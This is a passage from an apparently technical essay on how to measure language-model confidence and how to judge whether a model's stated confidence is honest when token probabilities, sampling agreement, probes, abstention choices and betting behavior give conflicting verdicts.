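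Kumaran's later study probed Gemma 4 at the same moment, right after the answer and before the prompt about abstaining. A probe for the later choice predicted it with an AUROC of 0.94, while a probe for correctness reached 0.66. The two probe directions were almost at right angles, much like Miao and Ungar's directions for accuracy and stated confidence. At the end of the question, before Gemma 4 had read the options, the probe for the later choice reached only 0.68. Gemma's disposition to give or withhold an answer therefore seems to form mostly around the time it answers. Stated confidence captures only part of this disposition, since even all three of Kumaran's signals combined predicted the choice with an AUROC of about 0.82.

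### Changing confidence to change the choice

Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, tested whether internal confidence affects abstention or only correlates with it. They gave Gemma 3 27B four-option SimpleQA questions with "abstain" as a fifth option, and shifted its hidden states along a confidence direction while it chose. Without this shift, it abstained on 28.2% of questions. The strongest shift toward low confidence raised this to 66.5%, and the strongest shift toward high confidence lowered it to 7.0%. Accuracy on the questions it answered was 59.2% with the strongest low-confidence shift and 53.7% with the strongest high-confidence shift.

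This is good evidence that the direction controls abstention, but it is less clear what the direction represents. The researchers built it by comparing questions where the model strongly preferred its best answer over abstaining with questions where it barely did, so the direction included a preference for answering.

Kumaran's experiment on Gemma 4 partly answers this objection. It took a direction computed in the first phase from the difference between answers with high and low stated confidence, then removed the part shared with token probability. Steering toward low confidence along the remaining direction made the model abstain more often. Steering toward high confidence had a smaller effect, perhaps because the model abstained on only about 15% of questions without steering. The part specific to token probability also changed the model's choice to answer or abstain, so both signals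 seem to affect it.

The two mechanistic studies disagree about the role of the model's state just before the answer. In the abstention experiments, that state explained 39% of the variation in stated confidence, but in the study of how models form their ratings, interventions at that position had no effect. The question format may explain this, because a model can start comparing four options before it answers, which is impossible with open questions. The probe may also have found information that the model doesn't use.

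### Bets and searches

If stated confidence measured a general readiness to act on an answer, it should also predict other actions. In *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) tested this for two actions in seven models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 8B.

The first task was betting. As a warm-up, the models had $100 to bet on a fair coin in a market that priced heads at a 25% chance. A $100 bet on heads pays $400 if it wins, or $200 on average, so a model told to maximize its expected money should bet everything on heads. GPT-4o and both Gemini models bet perfectly, and only Gemma 2 9B clearly struggled.

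The researchers then measured the models' confidence on real forecasting questions from Metaculus, showed them the market's odds, and told them to bet in line with their beliefs. At most 79% of any model's bets were on the side its confidence favored, and in many tests GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini bet against that side most of the time. The bets weren't random, since each model usually chose the same side when the researchers changed what it was supposed to maximize. The mismatch appeared with both stated confidence and token probability.

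However, the market's odds are also information. A forecaster who estimates 60% and then sees market odds that imply 80% can reasonably revise the estimate before betting. A bet that contradicts the first estimate may therefore reflect a new belief rather than a failure to act on the old one, though the mismatch is so large that this is probably not the whole explanation.

The second action was looking up an answer. The models answered TriviaQA questions, and in a separate conversation they could use a search tool, described as reliable, if they were unsure. Pal and colleagues checked only whether models searched less often as their confidence rose, without requiring any particular cutoff. They used a rank correlation where 1 is perfect consistency. Most correlations were positive but well short of 1, and those for Mistral Small's stated confidence and Llama's token probability were close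 to zero.

These results limit what we can say Kumaran's phrases measure. The phrases predict fairly well whether a model will stand by an answer it has just been shown, but a model's confidence is a weaker guide to whether it will look something up and a poor guide to its bets. The studies used mostly different models, and the search prompt didn't show the earlier answer, so part of the difference may come from the setup. Pal and colleagues think the confidence measures and the models' behavior are probably both at fault, but they don't settle the question. They also suggest that a model may have no fixed confidence to act on.

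### Is behavior a better guide to belief?

The best argument for judging a model's confidence by whether it answers or abstains is that beliefs guide action. We usually doubt people who say they are sure of a route but won't take it. A probe readout can predict correctness without affecting anything the model does, and a stated number may be a habit of phrasing, but the choice to answer or abstain shows how the model uses its assessment. In the Gemma experiments, a state present before the model faces this choice predicts it, and changing related directions changes the outcome.

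The best argument against using the choice as the confidence signal is that it reflects caution as well as confidence. GPT-4o withheld 72% of its SimpleQA answers under the standard prompt and 35% under the neutral one. The answers, phrases and token probabilities were the same under both, so the choice alone changed for at least 37% of the answers. If the choice were the confidence signal, removing a warning about mistakes would have made many flat answers look more honest. The choice is also only a letter the model writes in reply to a prompt, with no real user and nothing at stake, which makes it closer to a second statement than to an action.

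The choice to answer or abstain is most useful for checking whether a model's stated confidence affects what it does. It shouldn't replace the other signals. Wagner and Abend object to sampling agreement because willingness to repeat an answer isn't the chance that it is right, and the same objection applies here.

Researchers can partly separate confidence from caution by fixing the penalty for a wrong answer. If a right answer scores 1 point, a wrong one loses c points and abstaining scores 0, then answering has a higher expected score than abstaining only when the chance of being right is above c ÷ (1 + c). This threshold is 0.75 for c = 3 and 0.90 for c = 9. A model that is 90% sure should therefore answer when c = 3, but when c = 9 its expected score is the same whether it answers or abstains.

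Kumaran and colleagues tried a simpler version, telling models to answer only if their confidence was above a given threshold. When GPT-4o's scaled token probability was 0.80, it should have kept answering until the threshold reached 80%, but their fitted model had it abstaining half the time at a threshold of about 46%. If we took 46% as its confidence, "I am 80% sure" would overclaim by 0.34, although it matches the token probability exactly. This is the reverse of the earlier example, where the model's choices made a confident statement look honest and its token probability made it look like an overclaim.

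## Four rules for reaching a verdict when signals disagree

In all six cases, some statements count as honest by one signal but not by another, though the causes differ. Adjusting one signal's numbers removes some conflicts. Resolving the rest requires a rule for choosing among the signals.

### Why the verdicts flip

Two signals can put answers in the same order but on different scales. DeepConf's scale, for example, depends on the arbitrary choice to divide its raw scores by 8. Xi and colleagues found that their trivia probe ranked math answers well but gave them far too little confidence. Researchers can remove such differences by rescaling, which means fitting increasing curves that convert one signal's values into the other's, or both signals' values into rates of correct answers.

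Rescaling fails when the signals rank answers differently. GPT-4 gave its wolf answer a higher token probability than its keratin answer, but stated less confidence in the wolf answer. An increasing curve preserves order, so it cannot turn one signal into the other. The prompt change in Kim and Kang's tests affected both scale and ranking, so rescaling could undo only the rise in the average.

A result from weather forecasting, which *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) applies to language models, separates the two effects. The Brier score, a squared-error measure, splits into three parts:

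Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

Reliability is the calibration error, resolution is how well the signal separates right answers from wrong ones, and uncertainty depends only on how often the model is right. In the earlier example of ten answers, five had a confidence of 0.9 (four right) and five had 0.6 (two right). Reliability is 0.5 × 0.1² + 0.5 × 0.2² = 0.025, resolution is 0.04 and uncertainty is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, so the score is 0.025 − 0.04 + 0.24 = 0.225. Rescaling 0.9 to 0.8 and 0.6 to 0.4 removes the calibration error and lowers the score to 0.20. Resolution stays at 0.04 because the same answers stay grouped together.

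*When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* makes a similar distinction for models that must answer yes or no. Such a model answers "yes" when its output score for "yes" is higher than its score for "no". Suppose the "yes" score is higher by 5 and 4 for two true statements, and by 2 and 1 for two false ones. The model answers "yes" to all four, but subtracting 3 from every difference would make all four answers correct. If the differences were 5 and 1 for the true statements and 4 and 2 for the false ones, subtracting the same number from each could not correct all four answers, although a probe might still separate the true statements from the false ones. If a probe also failed, there would be no information for it to recover.

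Signals can also measure different things. Token probability applies to a particular wording, sampling agreement to an answer however the model words it, and a correctness probe largely to the question. Kumaran's results link stated confidence to readiness to commit to an answer. *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations* (2025) describes a harmless mismatch. When Llama 3.1 consistently declined to answer a trivia question, its replies expressed doubt but had low semantic entropy because they all meant the same thing. Ten replies of "Paris" and ten of "I don't know" both have an entropy of 0, so any curve that takes entropy as its input must give both the same output.

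A curve fitted to one kind of question can give the wrong confidence for another. Suppose unanimous answers to trivia questions are right 90% of the time, so a researcher converts an agreement of 1.00 to 0.90. Unanimous answers to questions about popular misconceptions might be right only 30% of the time, but the curve would still give 0.90.

| Signals in conflict | Main cause | What rescaling could remove |
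|---|---|---|
| Answer probability and stated probability in chat models | Repeating an answer differs from being right | The average gap on similar questions |
| Token probability under different prompts | Scale and ranking | The difference in average level |
| Hedging words and sampling agreement | Doubt about the truth differs from varied answers | The average gap on one dataset |
| Stated confidence and a probe | Ranking, and the probe's focus on the question | Much of the average overclaiming |
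| RCC, DeepConf and resampling | DeepConf's arbitrary scale, and ranking | The change of sign that comes from dividing by 8 |
| Stated confidence and the later choice | The choice also reflects caution | The average gap under one prompt |

### Is any signal the model's own confidence?

We would not need a rule if one of the signals were itself the model's confidence. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, argue that researchers who attribute credences (degrees of confidence in a proposition) to models usually mean it literally. Those researchers say they want models to be honest about their internal states. Calibrated numbers alone would not establish this, because a model could produce them by merely imitating a well-calibrated person.

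Keeling and Street consider it plausible that models have credences, but they find the evidence inconclusive. A model trained on human text may talk about confidence without having credences. Probes show that hidden states contain information about truth, but the probes would also work if the model had desires whose strength happened to correlate with truth.

Their skeptical argument is that even if credences exist, the usual measurements may miss them. A stated confidence is randomly sampled, so a model that replies 75% could have given a different number. Agreement across samples depends on the temperature and on limits to which tokens the model may choose, both of which the user sets. Token probabilities are assigned to words rather than to propositions, as credences are, and they could not find a satisfactory principle that links the two.

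In an invented example, someone asks a model whether St. Louis hosted the 1904 Summer Olympics. The model's first token is "Yes" with probability 0.50, another affirmative such as "Sure" with 0.10, "No" with 0.05, "Probably" with 0.20, and something irrelevant with 0.15.

| Principle | Credence | "It is probably St. Louis" (0.70) |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of "Yes" | 0.50 | +0.20, overclaiming |
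| Total for all affirmatives | 0.60 | +0.10, honest |
| Affirmatives ÷ (affirmatives + denials) | 0.92 | −0.22, underclaiming |

Keeling and Street reject all three principles. Counting only "Yes" ignores its synonyms. Adding up the probabilities of all affirmatives includes them, but the credences for and against the claim then sum to less than 1, because irrelevant tokens take some of the probability. Dividing that total by the combined probability of affirmatives and denials solves this problem but leaves out "Probably", which also expresses an attitude to the claim. Including "Probably" would mean combining its probability of 0.20 with the confidence that the word itself conveys, and Keeling and Street see no obvious way to do that. Rewording the question can also change the probabilities.

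Keeling and Street consider some replies to their argument. One is to sample at a temperature of 1 with no limit on tokens. Another is to collect many stated confidences and look at where they cluster, much as a person with a steady credence might report slightly different numbers on different days. They accept that these steps avoid distortion, but object that nobody has explained why a credence would show up in the resulting distribution.

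Later experiments provide part of an explanation. Kumaran's steering results suggest that something in Gemma 4 works partly as confidence should. But we expect a credence to both estimate the truth and guide action, and Gemma 4's directions for correctness and for the later choice were almost unrelated. It is therefore less likely that a single credence underlies both, although Kumaran notes that an estimate can be inaccurate and still count as confidence.

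Another reply is to define confidence by a measurement, as Yona and colleagues do with sampling agreement. The verdict then has a clear meaning, but it no longer shows that a model misreported its own state. I therefore treat the choice of signal as a convention that needs a defense, and each of the following rules should be judged on that basis.

### Four rules, three examples

An evaluator could fix one signal in advance, give a verdict only when all signals agree, use the best-calibrated signal, or use the signal that best predicts the model's behavior. The table applies these rules to the St. Louis sentences, the York answer and DeepSeek-R1-8B's average wording on AIME, with a tolerance of 0.15.

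The St. Louis example uses invented readings and two further assumptions: the probe has the best calibration record, and stated confidence best predicts whether the model stands by its answers. For York, Xi and colleagues found that the probe was the best calibrated of the three signals they compared on TriviaQA, followed by stated confidence and then token probability. For DeepSeek, resampling serves as the measure of sampling agreement.

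| Rule | "It is probably St. Louis" (0.70) | "It is St. Louis" (1.00) | York, "around 85%" (0.85) | York, "I think" (0.63) | DeepSeek's wording (0.834) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed signal: sampling agreement | Underclaiming | Honest | Signal missing | Signal missing | Honest |
| Fixed signal: stated confidence | Honest | Overclaiming | Honest | Underclaiming | Signal missing |
| All signals agree | Undetermined | Undetermined | Undetermined | Undetermined | Honest on three signals, others missing |
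| Best-calibrated signal | Overclaiming (assumed record) | Overclaiming (assumed record) | Overclaiming | Honest | ECE missing |
| Best predictor of behavior | Honest (assumed record) | Overclaiming (assumed record) | Behavior missing | Behavior missing | Behavior missing |

### Fixing one signal in advance

Yona and colleagues follow this rule when they define confidence as sampling agreement. Wagner and Abend prefer probabilities that the model reports explicitly, but as estimates of events rather than as a test of honesty. The rule's main advantage is that it fixes the meaning of "honest" before the results arrive, so researchers can't switch to whichever signal best fits the model's wording.

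The rule leaves open which signal to fix, and the St. Louis verdicts depend entirely on that choice. Naming the signal isn't enough either, because its value can change with the prompt and the other items on Kim and Kang's checklist.

Stated confidence is also a problem when the statement is itself a number, because the two match by construction, whether the model says "around 85%" or "around 99%". Asking again in a separate prompt would test only whether the model is consistent. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* also found that, in its models and task, stated confidence worked as a yes-or-no check on whether the output looked plausible, so it is a poor standard for graded hedges.

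### Requiring all signals to agree

If every signal shows overclaiming, the charge is hard to dismiss by disputing any one of them. Requiring unanimity is therefore attractive when a false accusation would be harmful. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* takes a similar position. It recommends judging faithfulness from several complementary views but doesn't require them all to agree.

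The drawback is that many statements get no verdict. With a tolerance of 0.15, no wording can be honest on every signal if the highest and lowest readings are more than 0.30 apart. The St. Louis readings run from 0.45 to 0.99, so wording that expresses confidence below 0.30 underclaims on all four signals, and wording that expresses anything from 0.30 to 1.00 is undetermined. For GPT-4's wolf answer, every wording is undetermined.

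The York example shows that missing signals don't always matter. The two available readings already give different verdicts on "around 85%" and on "I think", so no further reading could make the verdict unanimous. "It was probably York" would have barely counted as honest under both readings, with gaps of +0.035 to the probe and −0.15 to the stated confidence.

Under this rule, adding a signal can remove a verdict but never create one, so an evaluator who wanted to protect a model could add poor signals until the accusations disappeared. Applying the rule therefore requires first deciding which signals to count, which brings back the problem of choosing among them.

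Confidence signals agree on a verdict more easily when scores are averaged over several question sets. Across all five sets, DeepSeek-R1-8B's decisiveness averaged 0.717, compared with confidence scores of 0.730 from RCC, 0.766 from DeepConf and 0.682 from resampling. All three gaps are below 0.05, so the model's wording would count as honest under every signal even at that strict tolerance. On AIME alone, the signals give conflicting verdicts at the same tolerance.

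### Using the best-calibrated signal

Miao and Ungar come close to this rule. They treat a probe's estimate of accuracy, adjusted with an increasing curve, as the confidence the model should state, and steer the model toward stating it. On validation questions, they measure how much each steering strength changes stated confidence. For a new question, they look up the strength that should produce the probe's estimate and apply it while the model rates its confidence. On math problems, this cut the ECE of stated confidence from 0.149 to 0.037 for Llama-3.1-8B, from 0.351 to 0.033 for Mistral-7B and from 0.360 to 0.107 for Qwen2.5-7B.

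The case for the rule is that users mostly want to know whether an answer is right. The rule also avoids the skeptical argument, because a calibrated number is useful whether or not the model has credences.

But the rule makes honesty depend more on accuracy. DeepSeek-R1-8B got 62.8% of its AIME answers right, so any perfectly calibrated signal for those answers would average 0.628. Its wording expressed an average confidence of 0.834. By this rough comparison, the wording would clearly overclaim, by 0.206, although it counts as honest under all three estimators drawn from the model.

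The best possible signal is the answer key, which gives 1 to every right answer and 0 to every wrong one. Measured against the key, "around 85%" for the wrong answer York overclaims by 0.85, and "I think" overclaims by 0.63. Every confident mistake would then count as dishonest, so the rule could no longer distinguish being wrong from misreporting one's confidence. Restricting the rule to signals from inside the model only delays this problem, because researchers can keep training better probes on the answer key.

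The result also depends on how one measures calibration. On SimpleQA, a constant confidence of 0 would have a lower ECE than the probe that Xi and colleagues trained. Choosing the signal by ECE would therefore favor the constant, and every statement that expressed more than 0.15 confidence would count as an overclaim, even if it was correct. The Brier score is a better basis for choosing because it also rewards resolution, which a constant lacks.

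Which signal performs better can also depend on the subject. Xi and colleagues' probe did better than stated confidence on trivia but worse on math, so judging honesty by the better signal would mean changing the standard when the user changed the topic.

### Using the best predictor of behavior

Most of the evidence for this rule comes from Kumaran, who does not propose it as a test of honesty. Across 46 combinations of model, question set, prompt and confidence format, stated confidence predicted the later choice better than it predicted correctness, with an AUROC 0.16 higher on average. Someone who thinks beliefs are whatever guides action has a reason to prefer the signal that best predicts choices.

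This resembles the sense of "credence" common in economics, where a person's credences are derived from their choices. Keeling and Street explain that this approach requires the choices to follow consistent preferences. Pal and colleagues found that language models often bet against their own confidence, which makes it doubtful that the models meet that requirement.

The best predictor also differs between models. On SimpleQA, confidence phrases were a better predictor than scaled token probability for Gemma 4, and the reverse held for GPT-4o. Suppose both models say "I am 90% sure" with a stated confidence of 0.90 and a scaled token probability of 0.43. If we judge each model by the better predictor of these two, Gemma 4 is honest and GPT-4o overclaims by 0.47. Among the stated signals, phrases contributed most to predicting the Gemma models' choices, while numbers from 0 to 100 contributed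 most for GPT-4o and Qwen3.

How well a signal predicts a model's choices doesn't determine which scale to use either, since a signal and its square predict them equally well. If the signal is 0.70, its square is 0.49. If "probably" expresses 0.70 confidence, then "It is probably X" is honest on the original scale but overclaims by 0.21 on the squared scale.

If the rule allows probes, it may have the odd result that "probably" is seldom honest. Kumaran's probe was better than all the ordinary confidence signals combined at predicting whether Gemma 4 would later give or withhold an answer. Its readings fell into two separate clusters, and the smaller held 15.7% of the answers, close to the 15.3% that the model withheld. Such a probe gives an almost binary signal of whether the model will give or withhold an answer. Converted to probabilities, its readings would probably lie mostly near 0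 or 1, outside the range that "probably" describes.

### What outsiders can measure in closed models

A closed model is one whose developer doesn't release its weights. Outsiders can use it only through the developer's interface, which limits the confidence signals they can read.

| Signal | What an outsider needs | Access in closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | Ordinary prompts | Available |
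| Sampling agreement | Many repeated prompts, and ideally control of the temperature | Available, with limits on settings |
| Later choice to answer or abstain | A second prompt | Available |
| Token probability | An interface that returns it | Varies by model |
| Probe readout or RCC | Hidden states | Not available |

Evaluators can't always get token probabilities. Wagner and Abend wrote in May 2026 that closed models don't provide them, though repeated sampling can often approximate them. That isn't true of all closed models, because Kumaran, who works at Google DeepMind, used token probabilities from OpenAI's GPT-4o. The same study also used token probabilities from Gemini 3 Flash, but this is weaker evidence of outside access because Google makes Gemini. Kumaran describes stated confidence as the only measure available for many widely deployed models. Access may differ for a developer's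 newest model, so an evaluator has to check that model's documentation.

Reasoning models add another obstacle. Resampling a trace step by step requires the full reasoning text and a way to make the model continue from the middle of it, so it cannot be done through an interface that returns only a final answer or a summary of the reasoning.

Outsiders can therefore choose stated confidence or sampling agreement in advance and apply that rule in full, provided they can control the sampling settings. They can apply the other three rules only to the signals they can read, which can change the verdict. Under the agreement rule, an outsider with fewer signals may see no conflict and reach a verdict where the developer would reach none. Under the best-calibrated rule, an outsider who had only stated confidence and token probability for the York answer would use stated confidence and call "around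 85%" honest. The developer, who can also read the probe, would call it an overclaim.
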